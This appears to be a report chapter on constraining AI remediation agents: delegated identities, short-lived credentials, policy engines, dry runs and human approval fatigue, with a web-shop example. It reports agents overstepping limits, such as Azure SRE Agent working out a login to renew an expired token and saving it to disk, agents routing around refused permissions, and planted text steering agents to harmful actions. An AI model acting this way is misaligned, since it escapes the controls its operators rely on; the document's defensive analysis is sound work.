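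People also grant excessive permissions, so the problem is not peculiar to AI. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed. One vendor reports that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Many of those requests may have deserved approval, but the figure suggests that asking a person to approve each request is a weak way to keep permissions narrow.

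### Four ways to give an agent authority

The simplest arrangement is for the agent to share a service account with other programs. If the shop's backup script and release tool use the same account, the agent has every permission that either of them needs. The cloud provider's records show only the shared account, so an engineer may not be able to tell which program deleted a file. Disabling the account to stop the agent also stops the backups.

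A separate agent identity solves these problems. The agent has its own roles and entries in the records, and the organisation can disable it without disabling other accounts. Azure SRE Agent works this way, and its identity has no permissions until the customer assigns it some resources. However, everyone who uses the agent shares that identity. In an example from Microsoft, an engineer without administrator rights asks for a fix, a manager approves it, and the agent carries it out under its own identity. To establish who was responsible, an auditor needs a record of the request and the approval as well as the agent's name.

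With delegated authority, the agent acts for a named person or service and can do only what that person or service is allowed to do. Microsoft's observability agent, for example, works under the identity of whoever started the investigation and can't read anything that user can't.

Delegation is harder to arrange in fully autonomous mode because an alert can trigger the agent when no user is involved. Azure SRE Agent then uses its own identity, and it can temporarily use an administrator's permissions only if an administrator is available to approve. Microsoft's documents differ on how long the agent keeps those permissions. One says the agent returns to its own identity after the operation, while *Security Overview* says it keeps the administrator's token for the duration of the task, which could cover several operations.

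The shop could have an employee delegate permissions to the agent in advance. The lead of its web team might sign the response plan for failed checkouts, and the agent would then act within her permissions whenever the failed-checkout alert fires. If she changes jobs and loses her access, the agent loses it too.

Short-lived credentials are temporary tokens that an organisation issues to the agent for one incident. Between incidents the agent cannot change anything, and a stolen token soon expires. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) compares agents' needs with `sudo`, a Unix command that gives an ordinary user extra permissions for a specific task.

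During an early test of Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, the agent's GitHub token expired, so it read its own source code, worked out how the login process operated, and prompted a researcher to complete a login. It then saved the new tokens to disk for reuse. No attacker was involved. Microsoft now keeps real credentials out of the environment where the agent runs commands. A tool gets a placeholder credential that works for one call, one destination and one operation, and a proxy outside that environment swaps it for a real token.

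Secrets can still reach the agent in the data it reads. In another of Microsoft's incidents, the agent found a password or key in a customer's code. It repeated the secret in its report and stored it in memory, along with a reminder not to use it. Microsoft is piloting a filter that removes secrets before the model reads them.

Short token lifetimes protect mainly against token theft. A short-lived token can still carry broad permissions. If the agent's role permits it to delete volumes at any time, a system that issues a new token for every call will issue one for the deletion too. To protect against a misled agent, the organisation also has to remove the agent's permissions between incidents and grant only some of them for each incident.

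The best arrangement for the shop combines a separate identity for the agent, authority delegated by a named person, and credentials that expire when the incident ends.

### Effective permission on the web shop

When several limits apply, the agent may do only what all of them allow:

effective permission = agent's role ∩ delegator's rights ∩ task scope ∩ time window

*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) describes an access-control system in which an agent can open a document only if someone entitled to read it has delegated to the agent, and only while the agent is working in the part of the organisation the document belongs to. The delegation can have a time limit. In the paper's example, a user delegates to an agent for one hour, after which the agent loses access.

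Suppose the web shop's checkout starts failing at 02:00, after the afternoon's release. The four sets are:

- the agent's role, which covers any repair the shop might ever want from it;
- the rights of the web team's lead, who signed the response plan but has no authority over the firewall;
- the task scope for failed checkouts, which includes the firewall because new servers are sometimes refused by it, and customer records because some faults depend on what a customer typed;
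- the time window, which permits changes for 30 minutes after the alert and reading of telemetry at any time.

| Permission | Agent's role | Delegator's rights | Task scope | Allowed at 02:10 | Allowed at 09:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read telemetry | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Restart the web server | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Roll back the shop's release | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
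| Start another web server | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Install web server software | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Restart the database | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Change firewall rules | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Read customer records | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Restore a database backup | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Delete a database volume | No | No | No | No | No |

Each of the four limits on the agent's permissions prevents a harm that the other three would allow. The limit from the agent's role stops it from copying customers' details into its notes while looking for an odd character in a name. The limit from the delegator's rights stops it from opening the database's firewall to everyone. The task scope stops it from installing a vulnerable server version that a planted diagnosis recommends, and from starting an extra server that uses up the database's connections. The time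 window prevents a rollback at 09:00, which might undo a correction that the engineers installed at 08:00.

All four terms still permit the rollback at 02:10, but it can do harm. Suppose the afternoon's release closed a security hole in the checkout. An attacker who knows about the hole can cause errors and plant the explanation that the new release caused them. The agent then rolls back the release and reopens the hole. The same could happen without an attacker if the release really did contain a fault. Cutting permissions further would not help, because the shop wants its agent to be able to roll back a bad release.

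The limits also block some good repairs. If the true cause is a stuck database, the agent can diagnose the problem but can't restart the database, and has to call someone to do it.

### Choosing the task scope

Somebody has to set the task scope before anyone knows the cause of the problem. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested whether software could set the scope from a task description. The test used 600 office tasks at a fictional company with six departments. Each task was labelled with the permissions it needed, out of a possible 15. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 tasks and had it choose permissions for the other 100.

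Noyan measured exposure by giving each permission a weight of 3, 2 or 1 according to its risk. Limiting each agent to its department's role cut the weighted exposure by 27.9% compared with granting all 15 permissions. Also limiting the agent to the permissions the model chose for each task brought the total reduction to 84.4%.

Part of that gain came from removing permissions that the agent needed. The small model withheld at least one needed permission in 21% of tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model, did so in 11%, but it granted something unnecessary in 42% of tasks, compared with 23% for the small model. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should withhold needed permissions in fewer than 10% of tasks and reach a precision of at least 0.90. Neither model met both conditions at any setting.

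Permissions would probably be harder to scope for remediation, because Noyan's descriptions specify what somebody wants done, whereas an alert only shows a symptom. Noyan also warns that the model will grant too much access if an attacker can write part of the description. The shop should therefore base the scope on the alert rule, which its own engineers wrote, not on log entries or customers' tickets.

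Another option is to give the agent read-only access while it investigates, then grant the permission its diagnosis calls for. This removes much of the agent's standing authority and would work well for faults that no attacker has staged. However, an attacker who plants false evidence could lead the agent to request the permission the attack needs. For example, the agent might report that the server version was causing the errors and ask for permission to change it. This request would look reasonable, so whoever or whatever issues the credential would have to check the evidence.

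### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. Visitors to the web shop may request pages, but they don't have the agent's permission to change the shop's release. A visitor who gets the agent to accept a false diagnosis can therefore use the agent to change the release.

Better authentication does not stop a misled agent from issuing harmful commands. The command comes from the real agent with a valid token, so the cloud provider identifies the sender correctly, but it cannot detect that the agent's reason for the command came from text in a username field. Some tokens work only on the machine that received them, which stops a thief from using them elsewhere, but a misled agent uses its own token on its own machine.

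Colleagues can also exploit a shared agent. Microsoft describes how an employee with few rights could get the agent to do something the employee couldn't do directly, or teach it behaviour that later affects an administrator's session. Under Microsoft's remedy, the agent may never give the person asking more authority than they already have. Before the model starts work, that person's role determines which tools, memory and credentials are available.

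This rule works when a colleague asks the agent for something, but a visitor who plants text in a log doesn't ask for anything. The shop's alarm triggers the agent, which then acts with whatever authority the shop gives to alarms. The shop has to limit that authority as though a stranger could use it.

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, apply this standard to the whole system. They assume that an attacker completely controls the model and require that it still can't exceed its delegated authority. They built a broker that checks each tool call outside the model and tested it in 2,000 random scenarios in an artificial system with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised helper agent with a broad shared token could take all 8,100 actions, while one behind the broker could take an average of 1.5. Each check took about 2.6 millionths of a second, which is too short a delay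 to justify omitting it.

Dantuluri and Sundi, who work for a company that sells a related product, report that the broker "blocked" the confused deputy. This result follows largely from the design, since the broker allows only the actions in the delegated task. It blocks an attacker who wants something outside the task, but it would not block the rollback at 02:10, which is within the task.

Other proposals restrict combinations of permissions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* describes a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can be tricked into sending the data to an attacker, so one proposed safeguard is never to give an agent all three at once.

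Parkinson and colleagues build a version of this into what they call elastic least privilege. An agent starts with little authority and can lease more from a limited budget. The price rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination, by the factor

1 / (1 − φ),

where φ is the share of the combination that the session already has. With one of three properties the factor is 1.5, with two it is 3, and the system refuses the third outright. A property counts until the session ends, even if the agent has returned the permission, because the model may still remember what it read.

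Under the scheme proposed by Parkinson and colleagues, the web shop's agent could never read customer records in a session where it reads visitors' text and can change servers. This is a sensible protection against theft, but a false diagnosis can occur without private data, in any agent that reads untrusted text and can change something. Nearly every remediation agent does both. Parkinson and colleagues have not yet tested how well their scheme works in practice.

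### Two flaws in Azure SRE Agent

All these limits depend on software that checks identities and permissions correctly. In 2026, Microsoft disclosed two flaws in Azure SRE Agent's checks, neither of which involved misleading the model.

CVE-2026-32173 was a flaw in the SignalR hub, a component that delivers live messages. It allowed accounts from other organisations to watch an agent's activity. MITRE's *Azure SRE Agent Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the public record of the flaw, attributes it to improper authentication. An attacker needed no existing privileges and no help from a victim. The record rates the possible loss of confidential information as high but lists no ability to change anything.

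cve.yack.one's *CVE-2026-32173* adds incorrect authorisation as a second cause. The two are easy to run together in a service that many companies share. An account from another organisation may be perfectly genuine, and the service still has to ask whether it belongs to the customer whose agent it wants to watch.

An agent's activity is useful to an intruder because it can include log excerpts and fault details. The intruder could also use it to see whether a planted diagnosis had worked, which outsiders normally have to guess.

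MITRE's record gives this flaw a severity score of 8.6 out of 10, while STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-32173* gives 7.5, a figure that cve.yack.one attributes to the US National Vulnerability Database. The scores differ only in whether the damage is judged to extend beyond the faulty component. The higher score seems more apt, since the agent's messages can contain data from the customer's other systems.

Microsoft published the flaw on 2 April 2026, and STAR Labs lists an official fix and no known exploitation. The record marks the product as exclusively hosted, meaning it runs on Microsoft's machines, so Microsoft could fix the flaw centrally.

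CVE-2026-62830, published on 6 August, was more serious. According to Microsoft's description, reproduced in Lutra Security's *Azure SRE Agent Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026), a missing authorisation check let an attacker who already had some access gain more. Both that entry and *CVE-2026-62830* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, give the flaw a score of 9.9. The attacker needed only low privileges and no help from anyone else, and could cause serious loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Lutra Security's entry indicates an official fix and no proven exploit.

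The entries do not identify the operation that lacked the check. A missing check is especially dangerous in a remediation agent, which may have permission to change much of a company's infrastructure. If the service fails to check the caller's rights, those rights no longer limit what the agent can do, and a junior user might be able to direct an agent with an administrator's permissions without having to deceive the model.

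Customers can't inspect a hosted service for such errors, but they can limit the damage by giving the agent's own identity fewer permissions. Even a caller who bypasses the service's checks can't make the agent do more than Azure allows that identity to do.

### Standards for agent identity and tools

Most work on agent identity builds on OAuth, a standard that lets people give a program limited access to an account without sharing their password. OAuth issues the program a token with a list of permitted uses. *AI Identity* (2026) warns that if organisations apply OAuth to agents unchanged, the agent either reuses the person's token, and so appears to be that person, or gets a permanent key with broad access.

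An extension called token exchange is a better method. The agent presents its own credentials and the user's token, and receives a new token that lists the two identities in separate fields. The web shop's records could then show that the agent rolled back the release on the web team lead's authority.

*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) describes two more extensions. Resource indicators tie a token to a particular service, so a token for the firewall does not work on the database. Rich authorisation requests carry structured details of what the token's holder may do, and these could limit the holder to one server.

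OAuth works less well when one agent passes work to another. Ibrahim and Li object that a token's contents are fixed after it is issued, and that each further agent in the chain needs another token nested inside the last. Their system instead looks up the current delegations at every request, so it can respond when the web team's lead loses her access. However, this makes every request depend on a central service.

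Other standards fill some of the gaps. SPIFFE gives a running program its own identity and replaces the underlying keys automatically. Macaroons are tokens that let any holder add restrictions but let nobody remove them, so a main agent can give a helper less authority than its own. Dantuluri and Sundi checked nine standards and similar building blocks against eight requirements and found that none met all eight. They also found no standard way to combine the nine for agents that delegate to each other.

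Dantuluri and Sundi examined four systems and found that three of them, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, had no built-in limits on what a hijacked agent could do. Developers who use these frameworks have to add their own. Dantuluri and Sundi ran the test on LangGraph but only inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen.

The fourth, the Model Context Protocol, did somewhat better. Its authorisation rules of July 2026 use OAuth and tie each token to one server, so a malicious tool can't reuse the token elsewhere. They don't require each agent in a chain to pass on less authority than it received, and they don't record the chain.

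More standards are being drafted, though drafts can change or lapse. *AIP* (2026) lists several submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that maintains OAuth, including an authorisation profile for agents and a type of token that follows a single transaction. According to *AI Identity*, a NIST project on software and AI identity regards the lack of a standard format for delegation chains as blocking companies from adopting agents.

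Even the existing rules may not apply to a given tool, because Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional. Tools that support authorisation and communicate over HTTP should follow the OAuth-based rules. Programs that run on the agent's machine and communicate through standard input and output should instead take credentials from their environment, where other programs on that machine may be able to read them. The web shop could therefore connect its agent to a firewall tool that complies with the protocol but accepts every command. Before connecting the tool, the shop should test which commands it refuses and give it a credential that covers only the firewall rules the agent may change.

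## Checking each action before it runs

Even with narrow permissions, the web shop's agent can take a permitted action on the wrong machine or at the wrong time. A check just before each action runs can examine the action's target, its values and the state of the shop at that moment.

Suppose the shop has ten web servers behind a load balancer, which spreads visitors' requests across them. Someone starts guessing customers' passwords, the failed logins set off an alert, and the agent decides to block the network address the guesses come from.

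### From the model's choice to a command

Koutidis and colleagues, whose proxy screens what a security agent reads, also restrict the actions the agent can take. Their model picks from a closed action list, a fixed set of six repairs: block an address, stop a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user account, and run a ready-made script. Ordinary code then turns the model's choice into a command, whereas an agent with a shell would write the command itself.

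The proposed block goes through these steps:

1. The model returns the name of the action and an address, but no command.
2. A management program confirms that the action is on the list.
3. It compares the address with a strict pattern for network addresses. Other types of value have their own patterns.
4. It puts the address into a command template for the server's operating system.
5. The software confirms that the command uses a permitted program and contains no destructive patterns or special characters that could start a second command.
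6. A small program on the server runs the command.

Rate limits cap the number of actions in each cycle and impose a wait before the same rule can act on the same target again.

With this design, planted text can influence only which action the model picks and which value it supplies. However, the agent can make only the repairs somebody listed. Koutidis and colleagues acknowledge that their list favours containing attacks, and that patching or rolling back a configuration would need a longer list or a person's approval. The web shop could add "return to the previous release" as a seventh action, but it could not list a repair for a fault nobody has foreseen.

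Developers usually have to build the third step themselves. Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit of three agent frameworks. All three control which tools an agent can use, but none checks the values in each call by default.

### A live test with three attacks

Koutidis and colleagues staged three attacks on a working installation: password guessing, a reverse shell (a command session that a compromised machine opens to the attacker), and misuse of a valid account. The model proposed 41 actions in response to 54 alerts.

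| Attack | Alerts | Proposed actions | Choice of action and target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password guessing | 26 | 36 address blocks | Both correct |
| Reverse shell | 14 | 1 order to stop a process | Right action, wrong target |
| Misused account | 14 | 4 address blocks | Attacker's address, but the account stayed active |

One of the password-guessing alerts contained a planted instruction, and the model still proposed blocking the right address.

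In the reverse-shell attack, the model took its target from a field in the alert's metadata when it should have used the process number in the log. Koutidis and colleagues report that the pattern check would have rejected this value. The check catches a wrong value only if it also has the wrong form. If the field had held another process's number, the command would have passed.

In the misused-account attack, the model switched from the right action to one aimed at the attacker's address, the most prominent item in the log. The closed list meant it could switch only to another permitted action. But an intruder who has the password can log in again from a different address, so the proposed action would have done little good.

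The installation required manual approval throughout, and none of the 41 proposed actions ran. The test therefore shows what the model proposed, and the paper's claim that the checks limited the effects of both errors is based on how the checks should behave. Fourteen reverse-shell alerts produced only one proposal, and a list that restricts the model's actions can't make it respond to an alert. Koutidis and colleagues did not test planted text spread across several log lines.

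### A valid command with the wrong target

Web servers behind a load balancer often record the load balancer's address as the source of every request, unless they are configured to log the visitor's address. The shop's agent counts failed logins by address, finds 300 from one source and proposes to block it.

The action is on the list, the address is well formed, the template produces a correct firewall command, the firewall program is permitted, and this is the first block of the night. But when the command runs on all ten servers, they block every customer.

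This mistake can happen without an attacker misleading the model, but an attacker might also cause it deliberately. If the shop logs an address that visitors can forge, an attacker could make the failed logins appear to come from the shop's payment provider. Matching a value against a pattern can confirm that it is an address, but the shop also needs to know whose address it is.

### Rules about targets, timing and evidence

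The shop can put that knowledge into a policy engine, software outside the model that allows or refuses each requested action by written rules. In simplified notation, its policy might be:

```
REFUSE any change      if the target is on the protected list
REFUSE any change      during a change freeze
REFUSE any change      if it takes more than one web server
                       out of service at once
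ALLOW  block address   if it caused over 100 failed logins in 10 minutes
                       and the block expires within an hour
ALLOW  restart server  if all the other web servers are healthy
ALLOW  roll back       if the release is less than a day old
                       and did not change the database structure
                       and is not marked as a security fix
                       and this incident has had no rollback yet
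REFUSE everything else
```

A rule that refuses an action overrides one that permits it. The protected list contains the load balancer, the database, the payment provider, the monitoring system and the addresses from which engineers manage the servers. It prevents the mistaken block of the load balancer, whose address appeared on more than 100 failed logins and would otherwise qualify for blocking.

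The cap on servers prevents a chain of restarts in which each one overloads the remaining servers. The conditions on a rollback also protect against an attack that permissions could not stop, in which the attacker tries to get the agent to remove a release that closed a security hole. This protection works only if the developers mark such releases.

The facts these rules check have to come from sources that neither the agent nor an outsider can write to. The release tool can supply the age of a release, and the health checks can supply the state of the other servers. If the agent reported the servers' health, a misled agent could satisfy the rule with a false report. The count of failed logins is weaker evidence because visitors can raise it, which is one reason the block should expire.

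Many organisations write rules like these only in the agent's instructions. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of such instruction files in which 84% to 96% of the security rules had no matching control in the surrounding software.

### Policy engines

Open Policy Agent (OPA) and Cedar are widely used policy engines. OPA is open source and can apply rules to almost any structured data. Cedar, a language Amazon developed, is specifically for authorisation. Before acting, a program sends either engine a description of the request and gets back a decision.

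*OpenKedge* (2026) uses Cedar to control changes to infrastructure. Each request specifies who is acting, the action, its target and the circumstances, and Cedar evaluates it in less than a millisecond. One of the paper's rules forbids an agent from changing anything a person has changed within the past hour, unless the agent's trust score is at least 0.8. In the web shop, a rule like this would keep the agent from undoing an engineer's correction at two in the morning. Cedar can only allow or deny a request, but the system can send requests that match certain rules to a person.

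Some rules depend on earlier steps. For example, to allow only one rollback per incident, the engine must check whether one has already happened. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) proposes keeping a short running record for each task, with entries such as the number of steps so far, whether anyone has given approval, and the most sensitive data the agent has encountered. The engine can check this record instead of rereading the whole history.

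*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) identifies a deeper limit of policy languages, which assume that whoever writes the rules knows the possible actions and resources. With agents, this may not be true. The last line of the shop's policy safely refuses unknown actions, but this also blocks the unfamiliar repairs that make agents attractive.

*Sapien* (2026) tries to reduce this burden by having a language model write a new policy for each task, using the task description and the tools' documentation, before the agent starts work. An outsider's text therefore can't shape the policy. The approach suits a request such as "summarise these invoices" better than an alert, which describes a symptom and gives the model little information for writing a policy.

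*Sapien* also returns each refusal to the agent rather than to a person, so the agent can correct itself. This reduces interruptions, but the agent may look for another way to do the same thing. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle agents' permission requests, one interviewee had refused several requests and watched the agent continue by another route. The interviewee could not tell whether it still respected the intended boundary. A cap on refusals helps. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), its coding agent returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

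### Enforcement where the change takes effect

An agent with full shell access may be able to bypass a check that covers only its official tools. A check is more reliable in the system that has to carry out the change.

Kubernetes, which runs programs across a group of machines, sends every change through one central service, which first authenticates and authorises the request. Admission control then checks the content of the change and can alter or reject it before Kubernetes stores it. A component called Gatekeeper lets OPA make this decision. A company could use Gatekeeper to reject programs from untrusted sources, no matter who requests them. Admission control does not cover requests that only read data, and it can't monitor what a program does once it is running.

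*ActPlane* (2026) enforces rules in the operating system instead. The test used 361 office tasks that an agent could complete only by causing harm, such as stealing credentials or wiping a configuration. Without enforcement, the agent caused harm in 106 tasks. *ActPlane* prevented harm in 78 of these, using rules generated from the task descriptions without human adjustment. It can't stop harm that leaves no trace in the operating system, such as a damaging chat message.

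### Dry runs and checks for a way back

A dry run shows what a change would do without making it. Kubernetes can put a request through its normal checks and then discard the result. Tools that build cloud systems from written descriptions can list everything they would create, change or delete. At PocketOS, the agent thought a volume was part of the test system, and such a list might have shown that the volume held the production database.

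A dry run is less useful for the block on the load balancer. It would correctly list one new firewall rule but would not show that every customer's request arrives from the load balancer's address. The shop would need to test whether customers could still reach the checkout after the change. Bilal and colleagues note that network engineers already have mature tools that calculate whether a proposed configuration would break a required connection. They also caution that the tools' success in networking does not show that an AI agent has worked successfully with one checking its changes.

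If no such tool is available, the shop can try the block on one server and watch that server's traffic before applying it to the rest. The results of either test can go out of date, so the policy engine should check the conditions again immediately before the real change.

The engine can also require a way to undo an action. Before a rollback, it can confirm that the previous release is still installed. Before a deletion, it can confirm that a recent backup exists outside the volume to be deleted. A firewall change needs more care, because an agent that accidentally blocks its own connection can't send the command to undo it. A timer set on the server before the change can remove the rule automatically.

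A reversible change can still do lasting harm. The shop can close an exposed database in seconds, but it can't recover the copies that strangers have made. *Loop Engineering* (2026), which describes a system for running coding agents in production, therefore bars the agent from certain actions, including database migrations, writes to production data, changes to traffic and destructive clean-up.

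### What enforcement achieved in tests

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few studies to measure both the harm that enforcement prevents and the ordinary work it disrupts. In its main example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Planted instructions lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so only the file's history reveals the breach.

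Their monitor records where each file's contents came from and compares the pending action with the user's restriction. They used it to block actions by agents running on two small open models, with 120 attacks and 120 harmless tasks for each setting:

| Model | Harmful actions carried out: without check / with check | Harmless tasks completed: without check / with check |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52 / 6 | 104 / 100 |
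| Qwen3 8B | 58 / 7 | 110 / 106 |

The monitor took a median of 24 milliseconds per check, and each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. The monitor blocks an action when it lacks the evidence to judge it, so completion of harmless tasks fell to 76.7% when it received only part of the telemetry. A remediation agent often works when logging has failed or servers are unreachable, so a similar check might block actions most often during the worst outages. A fixed attack adapted to the monitor raised the number of harmful actions by the first agent from 6 to 12.

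Other results measure only coverage. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), software turned written safety rules for a medical-records agent into Cedar policies, then replayed recorded runs against them. The policies blocked 42 of 49 hostile runs that had passed the record server's own checks. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) reports that another system, PCAS, raised agents' compliance with policy from 48% to 93%.

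The test closest to remediation is of a "zero-trust" harness for cloud engineering by Sakhinana and Runkana. Under zero trust, no request gets through merely because it comes from inside the network. According to Shah and Kathrotia, the harness combines identity, authorisation, limited capabilities and isolation, and each run ends in either a verified deployment or a logged failure.

Vaughan (2026) describes the test second-hand in *Agentic Cloud Engineering*. It had 140 tasks from 14 areas of cloud work, including AIOps, each under six failure conditions. OPA Gatekeeper checked requests, and each run was limited to 20 recovery attempts, 500 tool calls and two hours. Across 840 runs, the harness denied every unauthorised request and allowed 139 of 140 authorised ones. Another gate ran commands to confirm that each stage had worked before the next could begin. When the researchers replaced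 this gate with the model's own report of success, four runs went on to the next stage when they should not have.

The perfect denial rate shows that the engine applied its rules, but not that the rules were right. If no rule protected the load balancer, an action blocking it would count as authorised. Task success ranged from 56.4% with the weakest model to 95.0% with the strongest, so the harness could limit the effects of a bad diagnosis but not correct it.

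### What a person approving the repair can see

A human reviewer could supply the knowledge that the rules lack. But reviewers also make mistakes, and how often they do depends partly on what they see. A message such as "Block this address, the source of 300 failed logins?" would be accurate in the load balancer case, and an engineer might well approve it.

Hossain and colleagues measured this with 80 volunteers, who each judged 12 requests from an agent. Half of the requests were harmful. Each volunteer used one of four displays:

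| Display | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated and linked to its evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

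Showing reviewers the evidence, even unlinked, produced most of the improvement. The further gain from linking it is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from 19.7 points fewer harmful approvals to 3.8 points more. With either of the fuller displays, reviewers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests when the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps.

An attacker can exploit the same gap by planting a false diagnosis. True details, such as the server's version, make the false cause more credible, and a display of the pending command does not include the evidence for that cause. A better display would show that the only evidence came from a username field that any visitor can fill in.

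### Habitual approval

Reviewers also become less attentive as they review more requests. In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent, and the experiment replaced one of each tester's permission requests with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated model-based check blocked 89% of the same commands.

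Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automated check the default in its own product. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than an engineer on a live system. Even allowing for both, 13.6% is a very low rate for catching obvious danger. A second reviewer would raise it to only about 25% (1 − 0.864²), assuming each reviewer catches 13.6% and their errors are independent.

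Observations of ordinary work suggest the same but are harder to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half, while comments on the code fell by 22% between the earliest and latest tenth. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. The agents may have improved, which would justify some of the extra trust, and Yu and colleagues do not claim to have established the cause.

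In a survey of developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review. Knowing about past incidents was not associated with more careful approval.

Poor prompts encourage users to approve actions without checking them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the action was approved automatically. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, for instance because it showed a short command that ran a script but not what the script did.

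Permission rules written in advance help only if they decide whether an action can run, instead of leaving that decision for later. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) compared three permission designs with 113 people from outside the software business. One group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence, such as deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the agent's requests. This group blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than people who judged every action separately. An operations team that marks every risky repair "ask" could have the same problem.

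### Better approval

Several changes make approval a stronger check, though researchers have tested few of them on remediation:

- **Tie the approval to one exact action.** *Loop Engineering* ties it to a particular version of a plan or program, so a later edit needs new approval. Shah and Kathrotia add that an agent which retries or restarts can carry out one approved action several times, unless the system counts how often it has used the approval.
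- **Show the effect and the way back.** *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts indicate whether an action is recoverable. The shop's prompt could state how many customers would lose access and when the block would end.
- **Ask less often, about larger decisions.** *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products that have a person approve a whole plan instead of each step. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single requests, which suggests that they read plans more closely.
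- **Watch the reviewers.** Yu and colleagues recommend rotating them and auditing long runs of approvals. The shop could also slip in an occasional harmless test request that deserves refusal, and so learn its own error rate.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) shows that such a design might need few interruptions. Agents completed all 97 ordinary test tasks with an average of 0.75 approval requests per task, but software acted as the approver. The paper also warns that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones concern the actions that matter.

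### Approval at night and at scale

The main objection to human approval is that it cancels much of the benefit of autonomy. The interruptions and delays are a bigger burden than the reading. If the shop's agent makes a dozen repairs a night and each takes 33 seconds to review, as with the best display in Hossain and colleagues' test, the engineer reads for less than seven minutes but wakes up 12 times. Customers may wait half an hour for each answer. By the last request she will probably not be reading carefully. A company with thousands of services would need people awake around the clock to approve repairs that are mostly correct.

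Attackers can make this worse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries. Anyone who can trigger the shop's alerts with web requests can do so at three in the morning and cause ten trivial incidents before the one that matters.

These are good reasons not to require approval for every repair, but they don't justify letting dangerous repairs run without it. The *Singapore Consensus* reports Microsoft's view that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* finds that screening by risk is the only approach claimed to offer both low fatigue and high security, but that no production system had adopted it. Somebody still has to define "high impact", and an agent that is confidently wrong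 will not mark its request as uncertain.

When a release leaks database connections in the web shop, the agent can restart the web servers one at a time during the night. This restores service for a few hours and is easy to check by rule. Rolling back the release can then wait for an engineer in the morning if the rollback fails any of its conditions.

### How the checks compare

| Check | What it stops | What it costs | What it misses |
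|---|---|---|---|
| Closed action list with typed values | Invented commands and malformed values | Repairs that nobody listed | A valid action on the wrong target |
| Policy rules | Protected targets, bad timing, too many changes | Upkeep, and refusals when facts are missing | Harm that no rule describes |
| Dry run | Changes with a wider scope than expected | Some delay, and support from the system | Consequences outside what the system can calculate |
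| Check for a way back | Permanent loss of data or service | Backups, and some useful but irreversible repairs | Harm before the reversal, such as leaked data |
| Human approval | Requests that look wrong to an attentive reviewer | Waiting, interruptions and fatigue | Plausible stories and routine-looking requests |

The checks in ordinary code should run first because they take milliseconds, whereas a request typically took about 14 seconds to go through the whole screening proxy, including the main model's answer. They also remain just as reliable after many bad requests. A person then has fewer requests to review and can concentrate on whether the diagnosis is correct.

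### Industrial systems

The same action can be far more dangerous in a factory or power station. Koutidis and colleagues warn that an automated response there could disconnect a sensor, trip a relay or stop a controller. Blocking an address might cut a pump off from its control system, and if that caused a spill, a firewall timer that later lifted the block would not undo it.

Guidance for such systems includes NIST's SP 800-82, which covers the security of operational technology (the computers that control physical equipment), and IEC 62443, a series of international standards for industrial automation. According to Koutidis and colleagues, SP 800-82 limits automated containment to actions that operators have vetted, and IEC 62443 contains the same principle. A closed action list fits this principle well, but an agent that invents its own commands does not, even if a policy engine checks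 each one, because no operator has vetted them beforehand.

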